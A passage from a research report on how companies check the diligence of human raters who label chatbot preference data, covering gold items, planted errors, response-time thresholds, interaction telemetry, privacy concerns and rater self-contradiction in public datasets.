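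The test was also easy in several ways. Liu, Cai and colleagues told everyone that the task contained an attention check that looked like the other questions and that their bonus depended on it, which probably made people more careful throughout. They kept only ordinary pairs with fairly clear answers. With only two checks, someone clicking at random would pass both a quarter of the time.

The results of the instructed checks may have been less clear because raters could pass or fail by simply choosing the safer reply. In the published version, one question asks how to use social media to make an ex-partner feel bad, and a line added at the end tells the rater to select Response 2, the harmful reply, which gives advice on hurtful comments and old photographs. A rater who compared the two replies carefully but skimmed the end of the question would choose the safe reply and fail. The other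 instructed check, about harvesting endangered species, tells the rater to select the safer reply, so a rater could pass without noticing the instruction.

### When looks and content disagree

Choosing the most certain pairs also selects the easiest ones. In the gold item about the ex-partner, the safe reply begins by calling the plan "a nasty strategy". In the one about endangered species, the safe reply begins by denying that an efficient and legal way exists. A rater who read only the first line of each reply and picked whichever sounded like a refusal would pass both items. That rater would also accept a reply that opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful instructions.

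Balancing the gold items by surface cue, as described earlier for length, can also catch this habit. In the train example, the wrong reply could set out its working in neat numbered steps, with 15:55 in bold, while the right reply is a plain "It gets in at 16:15." The polished reply could be wrong in half of the gold items and right in the other half, so that raters don't learn to pick the plain one.

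The company learns more from scoring the two groups separately than from an overall score. Suppose careful raters get 95% of these items right regardless of how the replies look.

| Rater | Score when the polished reply is right | Score when the polished reply is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 95% | 95% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the polished reply | 100% | 0% |
| Picks the polished reply on 40% of items, careful on the rest | 97% | 57% |

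The gap between the two scores equals the share of items on which the rater judges by polish. This holds even if the rater picks at random on some other items, because random picks lower both scores equally. The last rater in the table would score 93%, almost as high as a careful rater, on a gold set in which the polished reply is right nine times out of ten, but 77% on an evenly split set.

The method only detects cues the company has thought of. It also assumes that polish is irrelevant to the task. If the instructions ask for the more readable answer, a rater who prefers the numbered steps may be doing what the company wants, so the factual error has to be serious enough to outweigh the presentation.

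### Checking that an altered answer is really worse

Damaging an answer may not make people like it less. *DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026) tested this with AI-written scripts for Chinese five-episode dramas. Five raters compared 96 pairs of scripts, and in 30 of these one version was a deliberately damaged copy of the other. Some edits removed the hook at the end of an episode, gave lines to the wrong character, or deleted the setup for an event while keeping the payoff. Software confirmed that the rest of the script was unchanged. The raters didn't know which pairs contained damage, and for every pair they had to give a reason and quote a line as evidence.

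A majority of the raters confirmed the intended damage in 27 of the 30 pairs. Zhang and Su excluded the other three from their reference answers. A company that assumed all 30 alterations had worked would have had a wrong or unclear answer for a tenth of its gold items, and might have marked careful raters down for them.

They had also set an attention threshold of 75% on the altered pairs in advance, and all five raters exceeded it. Random clicking is therefore very unlikely, since someone flipping a coin would get at least 23 of 30 right only about once in 400 attempts. The threshold is less effective at catching partial effort, because someone who judged half the items carefully, with 95% accuracy, and guessed on the rest would pass nearly 40% of the time. The raters' time on the 96 pairs ranged from about two and a half to nine minutes per pair, and the threshold didn't distinguish between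 them.

This test is somewhat circular because the same five people's ratings served as evidence both that the alterations were valid and that the raters were attentive. If most of them had missed a subtle flaw through carelessness, the alteration would have looked invalid. A separate panel could check the altered pairs first, at extra cost. Factual errors like the wrong arrival time avoid the problem because a company can verify them without asking anyone's opinion.

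### Most failures may not mean carelessness

As in the earlier example with 60 gold items, even a good check will flag some careful raters by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are careless, and a check flags 60 of them along with 5% of the 900 careful raters, which is 45 people. Of the 105 flagged raters, 57% are careless. If the company dismisses all 105, it loses 45 careful raters and keeps 40 careless ones.

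The result depends heavily on how common carelessness is. If only 20 of the 1,000 raters are careless, a check with the same error rates catches 12 of them and wrongly fails 49 careful raters, so about 80% of the raters it flags are careful.

A second check helps if the company flags only people who fail both. If failures on the two checks were independent, the company would catch 36 of the 100 careless raters and wrongly flag only two or three careful ones. The share of flagged raters who are careless would rise from 57% to 94%, but 64 careless raters would go unflagged. Failures probably aren't independent, though, because a careful rater who misunderstood the instructions once may well misunderstand them again. That would make the second check less useful than in this calculation.

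If an attention check like Pew's caught 16 of the 100 careless raters and wrongly failed 1% of the careful raters, 64% of the people it flagged would be careless. That is slightly higher than the 57% above, but the company would miss 84 careless raters instead of 40. The accuracy of the flags is therefore a poor measure of a check unless the company also knows how many careless people pass.

These numbers are a reason to start with a mild response. A warning does very little harm to a careful rater, and the company can then give flagged raters more gold items before deciding whether to remove anyone. Le and colleagues' system worked roughly this way, warning workers before blocking them.

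### Raters who recognize the gold items

Items in a small gold set recur across workers, which can expose them. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) considers a job with 2,000 ordinary questions, each answered by three workers, and 100 gold items. Every worker starts with a quiz of ten gold items and then sees one more on each page of ten questions. If each worker completes three pages, the job needs about 220 workers, and the average gold item appears about 29 times. No single worker sees a repeat, but workers who pool the questions they have seen could notice that some recur.

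In Checco and colleagues' model of such a job, workers who pool their information have a more than 99.9% chance of recognizing a gold item once 50 people have taken part. A larger gold set makes gold items much harder to recognize. When they make up more than 16% of the questions and workers complete 30 questions each, the chance is below 20% a quarter of the way through the job.

In their 2020 paper, Checco and colleagues replayed the records of two real jobs and simulated workers who answered carefully only when they suspected a gold item. These workers could neglect between half and four-fifths of the questions and still stay above the 70% pass mark. But in the simulation, every worker took part in the scheme. If only a tenth did, they would save almost no time.

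The researchers also tried it with people, with more encouraging results for employers. They had 244 workers decide whether customer reviews of clothes and shoes mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some of the workers had a tool that marked every gold item. Those workers spent longer on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others. Average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% without the tool to 87.3% with it. Leaving out the first three pages, when workers were still testing the tool, accuracy on the unmarked questions rose from 64% to 92%. A tool that missed a third of the gold items and gave uncertain results for another third made no detectable difference.

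Checco and colleagues suggest that workers did better because they no longer had to worry about hidden tests. That may be part of the reason, but the workers also knew that the people running the job had given them the tool. A worker who secretly used such a tool to save time might behave much more like the simulated workers. Excluding the first three pages also made the improvement on unmarked questions look larger, so another study would need to confirm it.

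The defenses mostly cost money. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold items from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job. Showing the least-seen gold items first made no significant difference in their simulations, and they found only limited value in collecting more labels for each ordinary question. Keeping the same workers for longer is more promising, because fewer new people take the opening quiz and the gold items recur less often. Looking for workers who rush through ordinary questions can also help, but risks punishing people who are simply fast.

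The best defense they describe is to generate new gold items continually, so that nothing repeats. This used to be difficult for anything more complicated than arithmetic. AI models should make it easier for chatbot answers, because they can write a new prompt, a good reply and a subtly damaged copy of that reply. Someone still has to confirm that the damage is real. This defense is more important for preference data than for most other data, because companies often collect only one label per comparison. If two raters discover that they have seen the same pair, it is probably either a gold item or one that the company repeats to measure agreement.

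### Planted errors can change how closely people look

Some oversight data depends on finding something rare, such as a harmful reply among thousands of harmless ones or a dangerous command among routine requests. Psychologists studying similar tasks in baggage screening and medical imaging have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one simulated baggage search that Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

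Psychologists disagree about how much of this is due to inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, and in most of the researchers' analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

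Other experiments suggest that inattention isn't the only reason people miss rare targets. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes studies that mixed a common target and a rare one in the same session. A person's general alertness should be the same for both, yet people missed the rare one more often. They may come to expect that it isn't there, or need more evidence before they report it. If so, a diligent rater could miss a rare flaw, and the miss alone would not prove low effort.

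Planting extra targets makes targets more common, which could change the behavior the company is trying to measure. Chen and Howe tested planting targets as a possible way to improve breast screening. Their volunteers searched noisy images for a faint letter, which appeared in 4% of the images. In one condition, extra images that always contained the letter raised the share to 44%, and the volunteers knew about them. In that condition, volunteers spent an average of 22.8 seconds on an image before declaring it empty, compared with 13.5 seconds without the extra images.

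The volunteers found more of the real targets but also seemed to raise more false alarms. A second experiment with shapes resembling tumors gave a similar result. Chen and Howe concluded that the volunteers had mainly become more willing to report a target, and found no convincing evidence that they were better at telling targets from noise. Both experiments were small, with 14 initial searchers in each. The condition without extra images also used two searchers per image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting.

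A larger field experiment found the same shift in paid labeling work. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) recruited 290 people on a medical labeling app to look for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images were gold items with feedback. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the ordinary images in every group, but either 20% or 50% of the gold items, depending on the group. In the 20% group, individual labelers missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the rest. Labelers in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images and raised more false alarms.

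The prizes may explain some of this. They depended only on the gold items, so a labeler who learned that 80% of those were healthy had a financial reason to answer "healthy" when unsure. Whatever the cause, the company's choice of gold items changed the labels, and this affected the image-recognition models that Epping and colleagues trained on them. Models trained on labels from the 20% groups missed more cancerous cells.

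Epping and colleagues found that gold items can also help correct the bias afterwards. Some labelers gave a probability that the cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. The researchers adjusted each probability p with the formula

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

where f(p) is the corrected probability and the known answers to the gold items determine α and β. A positive β raises every estimate, and α makes estimates more or less extreme. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1.1, an estimate of 30% becomes 56%, which turns a "no" into a "yes". The researchers corrected each labeler's estimates, averaged nine labelers per image and then corrected the averages again. In the groups with 20% cancerous gold items, this cut misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for yes-or-no votes from nine labelers. The second correction produced the gain. With only the first, the averages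 missed about 55% of the cancerous cells, which was worse than the yes-or-no votes. Epping and colleagues didn't test the second correction without the first, so the first may not have helped at all.

The kind of planted error matters too. In one baggage-screening experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people got better at spotting a rare tool when another tool appeared often, but water bottles in 44% of the bags did not help them spot a gun that appeared in 1%. Similarly, planting arithmetic mistakes might not help raters notice invented citations.

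These are visual tasks, and the effects may not be the same size when raters read chatbot answers. Still, if 1% of a rater's ordinary items contain a serious flaw and the company adds five flawed items for every 100 ordinary ones, the rater sees flaws about six times as often as they would without the planted items. The share of planted flaws they catch under those conditions may overestimate the share of flaws they would catch once the planting stops. A company could keep planting errors permanently. It could also plant them at different rates for different raters and see whether the catch rate falls as flaws become rarer, which would show how much the test itself was keeping raters alert.

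## Time on task and interaction records

Planted questions test only a small share of a rater's work, and someone has to write them. Telemetry (automatic records of how a rater worked) covers every item and adds nothing to the rater's workload. The simplest record is the time between opening a comparison and choosing an answer. If that time is too short for anyone to have read the text, the rater didn't read it. Most other telemetry is much harder to interpret.

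### The shortest time needed to read two answers

A minimum reading time is the number of words divided by a reading speed. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a review of research on speed reading, gives a range of 200 to 400 for educated adults. It finds little evidence that people can read very fast and still understand the text well.

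Two 400-word answers contain 800 words, before counting the prompt.

| Reading speed (words a minute) | One answer | Both answers |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 2 min 17 s | 4 min 34 s |
| 238 | 1 min 41 s | 3 min 22 s |
| 300 | 1 min 20 s | 2 min 40 s |
| 400 | 1 min | 2 min |

A threshold of 3 minutes 22 seconds is too high, because it would flag everyone who reads faster than average. Two minutes is also risky, because a careful rater can stop reading an answer once it is clearly worse. Someone who reads one answer in full and 100 words of the other needs only 75 seconds at 400 words a minute. One minute is safer, since hardly anyone could finish even one answer in less. In ten seconds, a rater reading at 400 words a minute can read about 67 words, or 8% of the text.

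A very fast choice can be correct, and it sometimes has a reasonable explanation, such as that one answer was blank or the rater clicked by accident. Thirty such choices in a row are hard to explain that way.

Slow answers are much weaker evidence about diligence than fast ones, because a rater can open a comparison, reply to some messages and click four minutes later. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers who spent longer labeling videos were only slightly more accurate. Time spent had a correlation of 0.227 with the share of correct labels they found, and 0.036 with the share of their chosen labels that were correct. Squaring these correlations shows that time accounted for about 5% of the variation in the first measure and almost none in the second.

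Average times can also hide suspiciously fast or slow ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), hired raters took an average of 150 seconds to score chatbot answers, and the researchers took 146. But in 8.36% of cases, two people's scores for an answer differed by more than two points. Many of these cases involved a rater who gave several answers the same score very quickly, or one who took more than 1,000 seconds. The researchers suspected that these raters had been negligent or had lost concentration.

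### Borrowing thresholds from exams and surveys

Students sometimes guess within seconds when a test doesn't affect their grades. To find these guesses, testing researchers plot the response times for each question. Rapid guesses often form a narrow spike near zero, with a clear gap before the broad hump of times from students who tried to solve the problem. The researchers set a threshold in that gap to separate the two groups. They can then check whether answers faster than the threshold are right about as often as chance would predict. If the plot shows no clear gap, one option is to set the threshold at a fixed share of the average response time, such as a tenth.

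Survey researchers often base the time threshold on word count. A common rule flags anyone who spends less than 300 milliseconds per word, which means reading faster than 200 words a minute. This suits short questions, where choosing an option takes up much of the time. For an 800-word output, the threshold would be four minutes, and the rule would flag an average reader who had read everything. The one-tenth rule, which sets the threshold at a tenth of the typical time, is too lenient. If raters typically take four minutes, the threshold is 24 seconds, so a fast reader could pass after reading a fifth of the text.

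A company would do better to plot its own raters' times and check whether accuracy on gold items drops to 50% for ratings made faster than the proposed threshold. This check can still miss raters who choose quickly by length or formatting, because they can beat 50% unless the company has balanced its gold items so that such cues don't predict the correct answer.

### Task fingerprints

In *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) tried to predict the quality of people's work from what they did on the page, a method they called task fingerprinting. A script in the worker's browser recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling, mouse movements and switches to another window, and logged the time of each to the nearest millisecond. Workers could press a button when they finished to send the log to the researchers.

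The software then merged each run of scrolling or mouse movement into a single event with a total distance, so that a worker couldn't fake a busy log by scrolling up and down. It also added a delay event for every 200 milliseconds of inactivity, so a pause of 1.1 seconds became five delay events. Without these, a worker who stopped scrolling to read would look the same as one who scrolled straight past.

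Rzeszotarski and Kittur illustrate this with two workers who each write two tags for an image. The diligent one pauses 1.1 seconds, types "outside", scrolls, pauses 1.8 seconds and types "playing". The lazy one types "man", presses Tab, types "dog" and waits 5.3 seconds before submitting. The lazy worker pauses longer in total, but only after writing both tags.

To make predictions, the researchers reduced each log to totals such as clicks, distance scrolled, number of different characters typed and time with the page in view. They also compared their own timings with those from Mechanical Turk, which they had used to hire the workers. In the first task, which took workers 73 seconds on average, the site's figure was off by an average of 21.1 seconds. A few workers had accepted a task and left it waiting for a long time. The average gap was 27.1 seconds in the second task and 37.4 in the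 third, so a company that relies on a platform's timings could badly misjudge how long workers spend on short tasks.

The researchers used decision trees to predict yes-or-no outcomes like cheating, and a form of regression to predict scores. A decision tree sorts submissions with a series of cut-offs, such as whether the worker scrolled more than a certain distance. The researchers trained each tree on nine-tenths of the submissions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had used every submission for testing.

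| Task | Submissions | What the model predicted | Result | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the nouns in a list of 40 words | 185 | Whether the worker got at least 80% right | 78.3% accuracy, or 83.2% with clicks included | 62.7% accuracy |
| Tag four images | 114 | Whether the worker cheated | 93.0% accuracy | 85.1% accuracy |
| Read a passage and answer nine questions | 63 | Number of correct answers | Correlation of 0.26 | – |

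The clicks helped in the noun task because workers had to tick the nouns, so someone who clicked very little had probably missed most of them. Rzeszotarski and Kittur noticed this and trained the second tree on scrolling, mouse movement and the gap between the two timings. But only 21 people produced the 185 submissions, and the same people could appear in both training and test data. Adding each worker's identity to a model raised the correlation between its predictions and the workers' scores from 0.33 to 0.89. The model without identities may therefore have succeeded partly by recognizing individual workers' habits.

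In the image task, the researchers asked half the workers to act like clever cheaters and do as little as they could get away with. Many of them did acceptable work anyway. Two judges marked 17 of the 114 submissions as clear cheating, and the tree relied mostly on the total time and the number of different characters typed. The character count again partly measures the answer itself, since a worker who leaves the tags blank types no characters. A rater who picks between two chatbot replies makes one click whether or not they have read the replies.

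The reading task is the closest to rating chatbot answers, and it had the weakest result. Its correlation of 0.26 means the records accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. Pasting was one of the more useful features, and it was unexpectedly associated with higher scores, because many successful workers pasted their short answer from the passage.

### Predicting whether a label is right

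Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, applied the same idea on a larger scale. They used records of 3,984 tasks in which 106 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. They counted a label as correct if it matched an expert's.

Their best model based on behavior alone used counts of short action sequences, such as two clicks followed by a scroll, and combined 50 decision trees. They compared it with a method that used only each worker's past accuracy and with a single decision tree similar to Rzeszotarski and Kittur's.

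| Method | Accuracy, tasks from known workers | Accuracy, workers the model had never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Assume every label is correct | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Single decision tree, 2011 style | 61.5% | 60.4% |
| Past accuracy only | 69.6% | Not possible |
| Sequences of actions only | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Sequences of actions and past accuracy | 70.3% | Not possible |

The best result, 70.3%, was 4.7 percentage points higher than assuming every label was correct, but only 0.7 points higher than using workers' past accuracy, a difference of about 28 labels out of 3,984. The 2011-style tree did worse than assuming every label was correct. Behavioral records look most useful for new workers, who have no track record, though the gain for them was only 3.2 points.

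An accuracy gain of 3.2 points over assuming that every label is correct is too small to justify penalizing anyone. It means the model flagged about three more wrong labels than right ones in every 100 labels. If it flagged 20 of those 100, 11 or 12 of the flagged labels would be wrong and 8 or 9 would be right. Even a wrong label doesn't show that the worker was careless, because they may have misunderstood the topic.

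Goyal and colleagues also tried to predict each worker's accuracy over their last five tasks. By their figures, predictions based on the action sequences were typically off by about 22 percentage points, compared with 23 for guessing the average for everyone. Much of that error is unavoidable, because accuracy over five tasks can only change in steps of 20 points. A company would face the same problem if it judged a rater on a handful of items.

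Weak evidence can still help when a company uses it across many labels. Goyal and colleagues gave more weight to labels that the model predicted were more reliable and dropped those with the lowest predicted reliability. At the best cut-off they tried, the combined labels were 72.0% accurate, compared with 64.9% for a simple majority vote. In a simulation, they also used the predictions to decide which pages needed another label, and matched the majority vote's accuracy with 9% fewer labels. A buyer of preference data could similarly send the most doubtful comparisons to a second rater without accusing the first of failing to check.

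Records may be more convincing when they show a specific action rather than a general style of working. Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms*, studied 547 people who predicted political events. They grouped workers by the order and timing of their actions, without needing any correct answers. This identified underperforming workers, including some who had copied the crowd's average forecast. In the logs, a worker who opens the chart of average forecasts and submits the same numbers looks different from one who spends seven minutes on news articles.

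For chatbot answers, a company could record whether the rater opened a cited source or ran a piece of code. Bai and colleagues' raters often preferred replies with broken links, and a log of link clicks would have shown whether anyone had tried them. Opening a page doesn't prove that the rater read it, and these records would miss anything the rater looked up on another device. But they are a more direct measure of verification than counts of mouse movements.

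### Response time and strength of preference

A rater may choose quickly out of carelessness or because the choice is easy. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with a drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person's leaning drifts toward the better option while random noise pushes it back and forth, and the person chooses when it reaches one of two boundaries. A larger difference between the options produces a faster drift and usually a faster choice.

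Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this idea to train reward models. If g is the reward gap between the two answers and b is the distance to each boundary, then

$$P(\text{picks } y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bg}}, \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{b\tanh(bg)}{g}$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as the gap grows. For two equally good answers, the average time is b². With b = ½, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

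The distance b represents caution, so a smaller b is one way to represent low effort. If a careful rater has b = ½ and a hasty one has b = ¼, the hasty rater chooses as if every gap were half its real size, which is how Liu, Cai and colleagues model partial effort. The table sets the careful rater's average time on an even pair to 100.

| Reward gap | Careful rater picks the better answer | Careful rater's time | Hasty rater picks the better answer | Hasty rater's time |
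|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 25 |
| 3 | 95% | 60 | 82% | 21 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33 | 95% | 15 |

The careful rater takes 33 units on a very clear pair, not much more than the 25 the hasty rater takes on an even one. A company therefore can't tell them apart from a single time unless it knows how hard the pair is. Over many pairs, the careful rater spends three times as long on even pairs as on very clear ones, while the hasty rater spends less than twice as long. Someone flipping a coin would take the same time on both kinds of pair. In principle, a company could look for raters who don't slow down on hard comparisons.

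Reading time could easily hide this pattern. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and on preferences between images, which people take in almost at once. They note that researchers often treat the time needed to take in an image as constant, but that reading time may depend on the text. With two 400-word answers, a rater might read for three minutes and decide in two seconds. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that response times can help a model adapt to a new person's tastes when choices alone can't, but its proof also assumes that people's decisions follow a drift-diffusion process.

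Response times recorded in real preference data have been disappointing so far. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 workers compared chatbot answers. Because some people are faster than others, they compared times only within the same worker, and they grouped the comparisons by length. With simulated response times, their method had matched ordinary training while using only 61–83% of the data. It performed poorly with MultiPref's real times, and they concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength there. They suggest this may be because the recorded times also included rating several qualities and justifying the choice. A company that wants useful times should probably stop timing when the rater makes the choice.

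### Watching people read chatbot answers

Several recent studies have recorded people while they compared chatbot answers. The one closest to ordinary rating work is *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). In it, 300 raters judged 1,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' data, with three raters for each comparison. The screen blurred the text except around the mouse pointer, so the researchers could estimate which words each rater read and for how long.

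Raters often decided before reaching the end of the answers. They skipped an average of about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly toward the end of each. In about half of the comparisons they reread some text, most often in the answer they went on to choose.

Raters who agreed with each other read slightly faster than those who disagreed (315 versus 338 milliseconds per word) and covered almost the same share of the words (58% versus 57%), which suggests that slow, complete reading is not a good sign of quality. Those who agreed were more likely to have reread something, but going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. The slower readers may well have been struggling with pairs of answers that were closer in quality, in which case the extra time was a sign of care. The mouse interface slowed people down, and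 some said it helped them focus, so these times may not apply to an ordinary screen.

Eye tracking measures attention more directly, but the results are just as hard to interpret. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they read chatbot answers. The chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones and used longer words, so extra time on a chosen answer might only reflect its length.

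Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used ordinary webcams to estimate where Mechanical Turk workers were looking about ten times a second. The workers asked chatbots about topics that interested them and then rated the replies. Some read steadily to the end, others moved back and forth, and some barely read the reply at all. On long replies, the mouse followed the eyes fairly closely because people had to scroll. On short replies, the two were only weakly related, so a still mouse is poor evidence that someone isn't reading.

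Chang and colleagues also used the recordings to screen workers, setting minimums for how much of a worker's gaze fell on the replies and how many characters the worker viewed. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one minimum. They then looked at the workers' written summaries of the conversations and removed 24 people, so at least 15 of the 39 stayed in the dataset. If the summaries were a fair guide, dismissing everyone below the minimums would have removed many acceptable workers.

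The same study found that mouse and gaze records predicted which of two replies a person preferred with 64% accuracy, compared with about 55% from the text alone. The 64% is probably a little high, because the researchers selected the most useful features using all of the data, including the test comparisons. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. People tended to spend longer on the reply they liked and to finish it, so a diligence score that penalized uneven reading would lower people's scores for having a preference.

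These studies tested interaction records on preference data, but none independently measured raters' diligence. They compared the records with agreement, preference or preference strength, and Chang and colleagues excluded people based on the records without checking how many exclusions were correct. A better test would randomly assign some raters to hurry, plant gold items throughout, and see whether the records identified the hurried raters more accurately than a simple time threshold.

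### Spoofing, fairness and privacy

Raters can fake diligence if they know what the company records. They can get around a minimum time by waiting before they click, and a small program can scroll and pause like a person. Rzeszotarski and Kittur's merged events stop only the crudest tricks. A rater who is paid per task and must wait three minutes per comparison still gains little from not reading, but a rater paid by the hour loses nothing by waiting. Fake scrolling doesn't help a rater find the error in a gold item, which is a good reason to use interaction records and gold items together. Pasted text and typing patterns raise the separate question of whether an AI wrote the answer.

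Missing records are poor evidence of cheating. Browsers report events differently, and some extensions block recording scripts. Rzeszotarski and Kittur excluded 15 of 200 submissions in the noun task because the browser sent no log.

Telemetry can also be misleading about people who work in unusual ways. A blind rater using a screen reader may never move the mouse, and a rater who navigates by keyboard will leave a very different log from most. People who have dyslexia or are reading in a second language may need much longer than average. De Langis and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, so their reading times are no guide for non-native speakers. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Brysbaert warned that even a target of 300 words a minute is unrealistic for most people. An employer's time limit can also make conscientious raters work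 suspiciously fast.

A company can avoid some of these problems by setting a low minimum time and no maximum, comparing raters with their own earlier work, and letting them explain an odd record before it affects their pay. However, comparing raters with their own earlier work can miss someone who has been careless from the first day, because their record will look consistent.

Skilled raters may be fast for good reasons. A programmer might see in seconds that a function will never finish running, and not need to read the rest of the answer. The company can avoid penalizing such raters by treating speed as a reason to test them further with gold items, and dropping the concern if they do well. The gold items need to include errors late in the text, or a rater who reads only the opening lines will also do well.

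Detailed records can reveal more than the company needs, which makes privacy harder to protect. A keystroke log can capture private text, and de Langis and colleagues note that mouse data could identify someone. Chang and colleagues kept no video and removed workers' names, but they warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without consent. Rzeszotarski and Kittur made sending the log optional, but that works less well in a job, where a rater who refuses may worry about losing work.

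A company can reduce the intrusion by recording only how long the page was in view, whether the rater reached the end of each answer, and whether they opened any sources. This would cover most of the uses described here without storing keystrokes or faces. Raters who know about these records can fake them more easily, but they can also correct mistakes, and some may read more carefully.

Even a weak warning sign can help a company decide which raters to send gold items to. Suppose a tenth of raters are careless, and the sign appears for 40% of them and for 20% of the rest. Only 18% of the flagged raters would be careless, but gold items sent to this group would reach careless raters nearly twice as often as gold items sent at random.

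## Consistency, agreement and written reasons

Often the only evidence available is the submitted labels and perhaps some comments. Widely used preference datasets rarely include timings or repeated items, and a company checking old data can't add them afterwards. The labels can still show that a rater contradicts themselves or everyone else, but they are much less useful for working out why.

### Raters who contradict themselves

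Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains scores from 1,500 people, who talked to chatbots and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the rater. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 people's scores for 150 requests to an AI, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

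Neither dataset had planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-repeats. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by 15 or more points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

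In the most striking case, a rater wrote "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change a lot when people can say they don't know.

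The researchers then classified the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", opinions the rater forms on the spot and might form differently next time. For example, one rater scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. One case looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The remaining four suggested confusion or inattention. In one of these, the chatbot had only repeated the user's question, and the rater scored it 1 and 47. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the rater hadn't read the reply when giving it 47.

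### What counts as a contradiction

In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. The other 71 don't show that the rater changed their mind, because the replies differed and may have deserved different scores.

Some of the 44 exact repeats may not come from separate occasions either. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, raters saw two replies from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. One repeated prompt is "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", with identical replies scored 100 and 50. The rater probably didn't type that sentence in two separate conversations. If both replies were on one screen, the rater may have assumed that one had to be better, or may have scored only one of them. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle,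 the raters may not have moved it for those scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a much wider search of PRISM, which found 43,933 similar pairs and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%. The rate hardly changes when the required similarity rises from 0.6 to 1, which is suspicious because closer matches should get closer scores. This is probably because most of these pairs are different replies to the same prompt, which raters were supposed to tell apart. The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, a figure that seems to come from this wider set.

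The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests. The researchers judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, they thought one request was more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. A 15-point difference counted as inconsistent in all seven pairs. The paper's more detailed results allow a rough split of the 240.

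| What the rater did | Number |
|---|---|
| Scored the same request, in different words, more than 30 points apart | 47 |
| Scored the same request, in different words, 16 to 30 points apart | 35 |
| Scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher | 106 |
| Scored the more harmful request more than 15 points lower | 31 |
| Remainder, probably differences of exactly 15 points | 21 |

In 106 of the 240 cases, the rater did what the researchers thought a sensible person would do. Ghafouri and colleagues' stricter count includes only the 47 large differences and the 31 in the wrong direction, or 78 of 673 (11.6%). This is a better estimate of how often raters contradicted themselves, though it still depends on one researcher's judgment of which requests were equivalent and which were worse.

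### The harm labels that flipped

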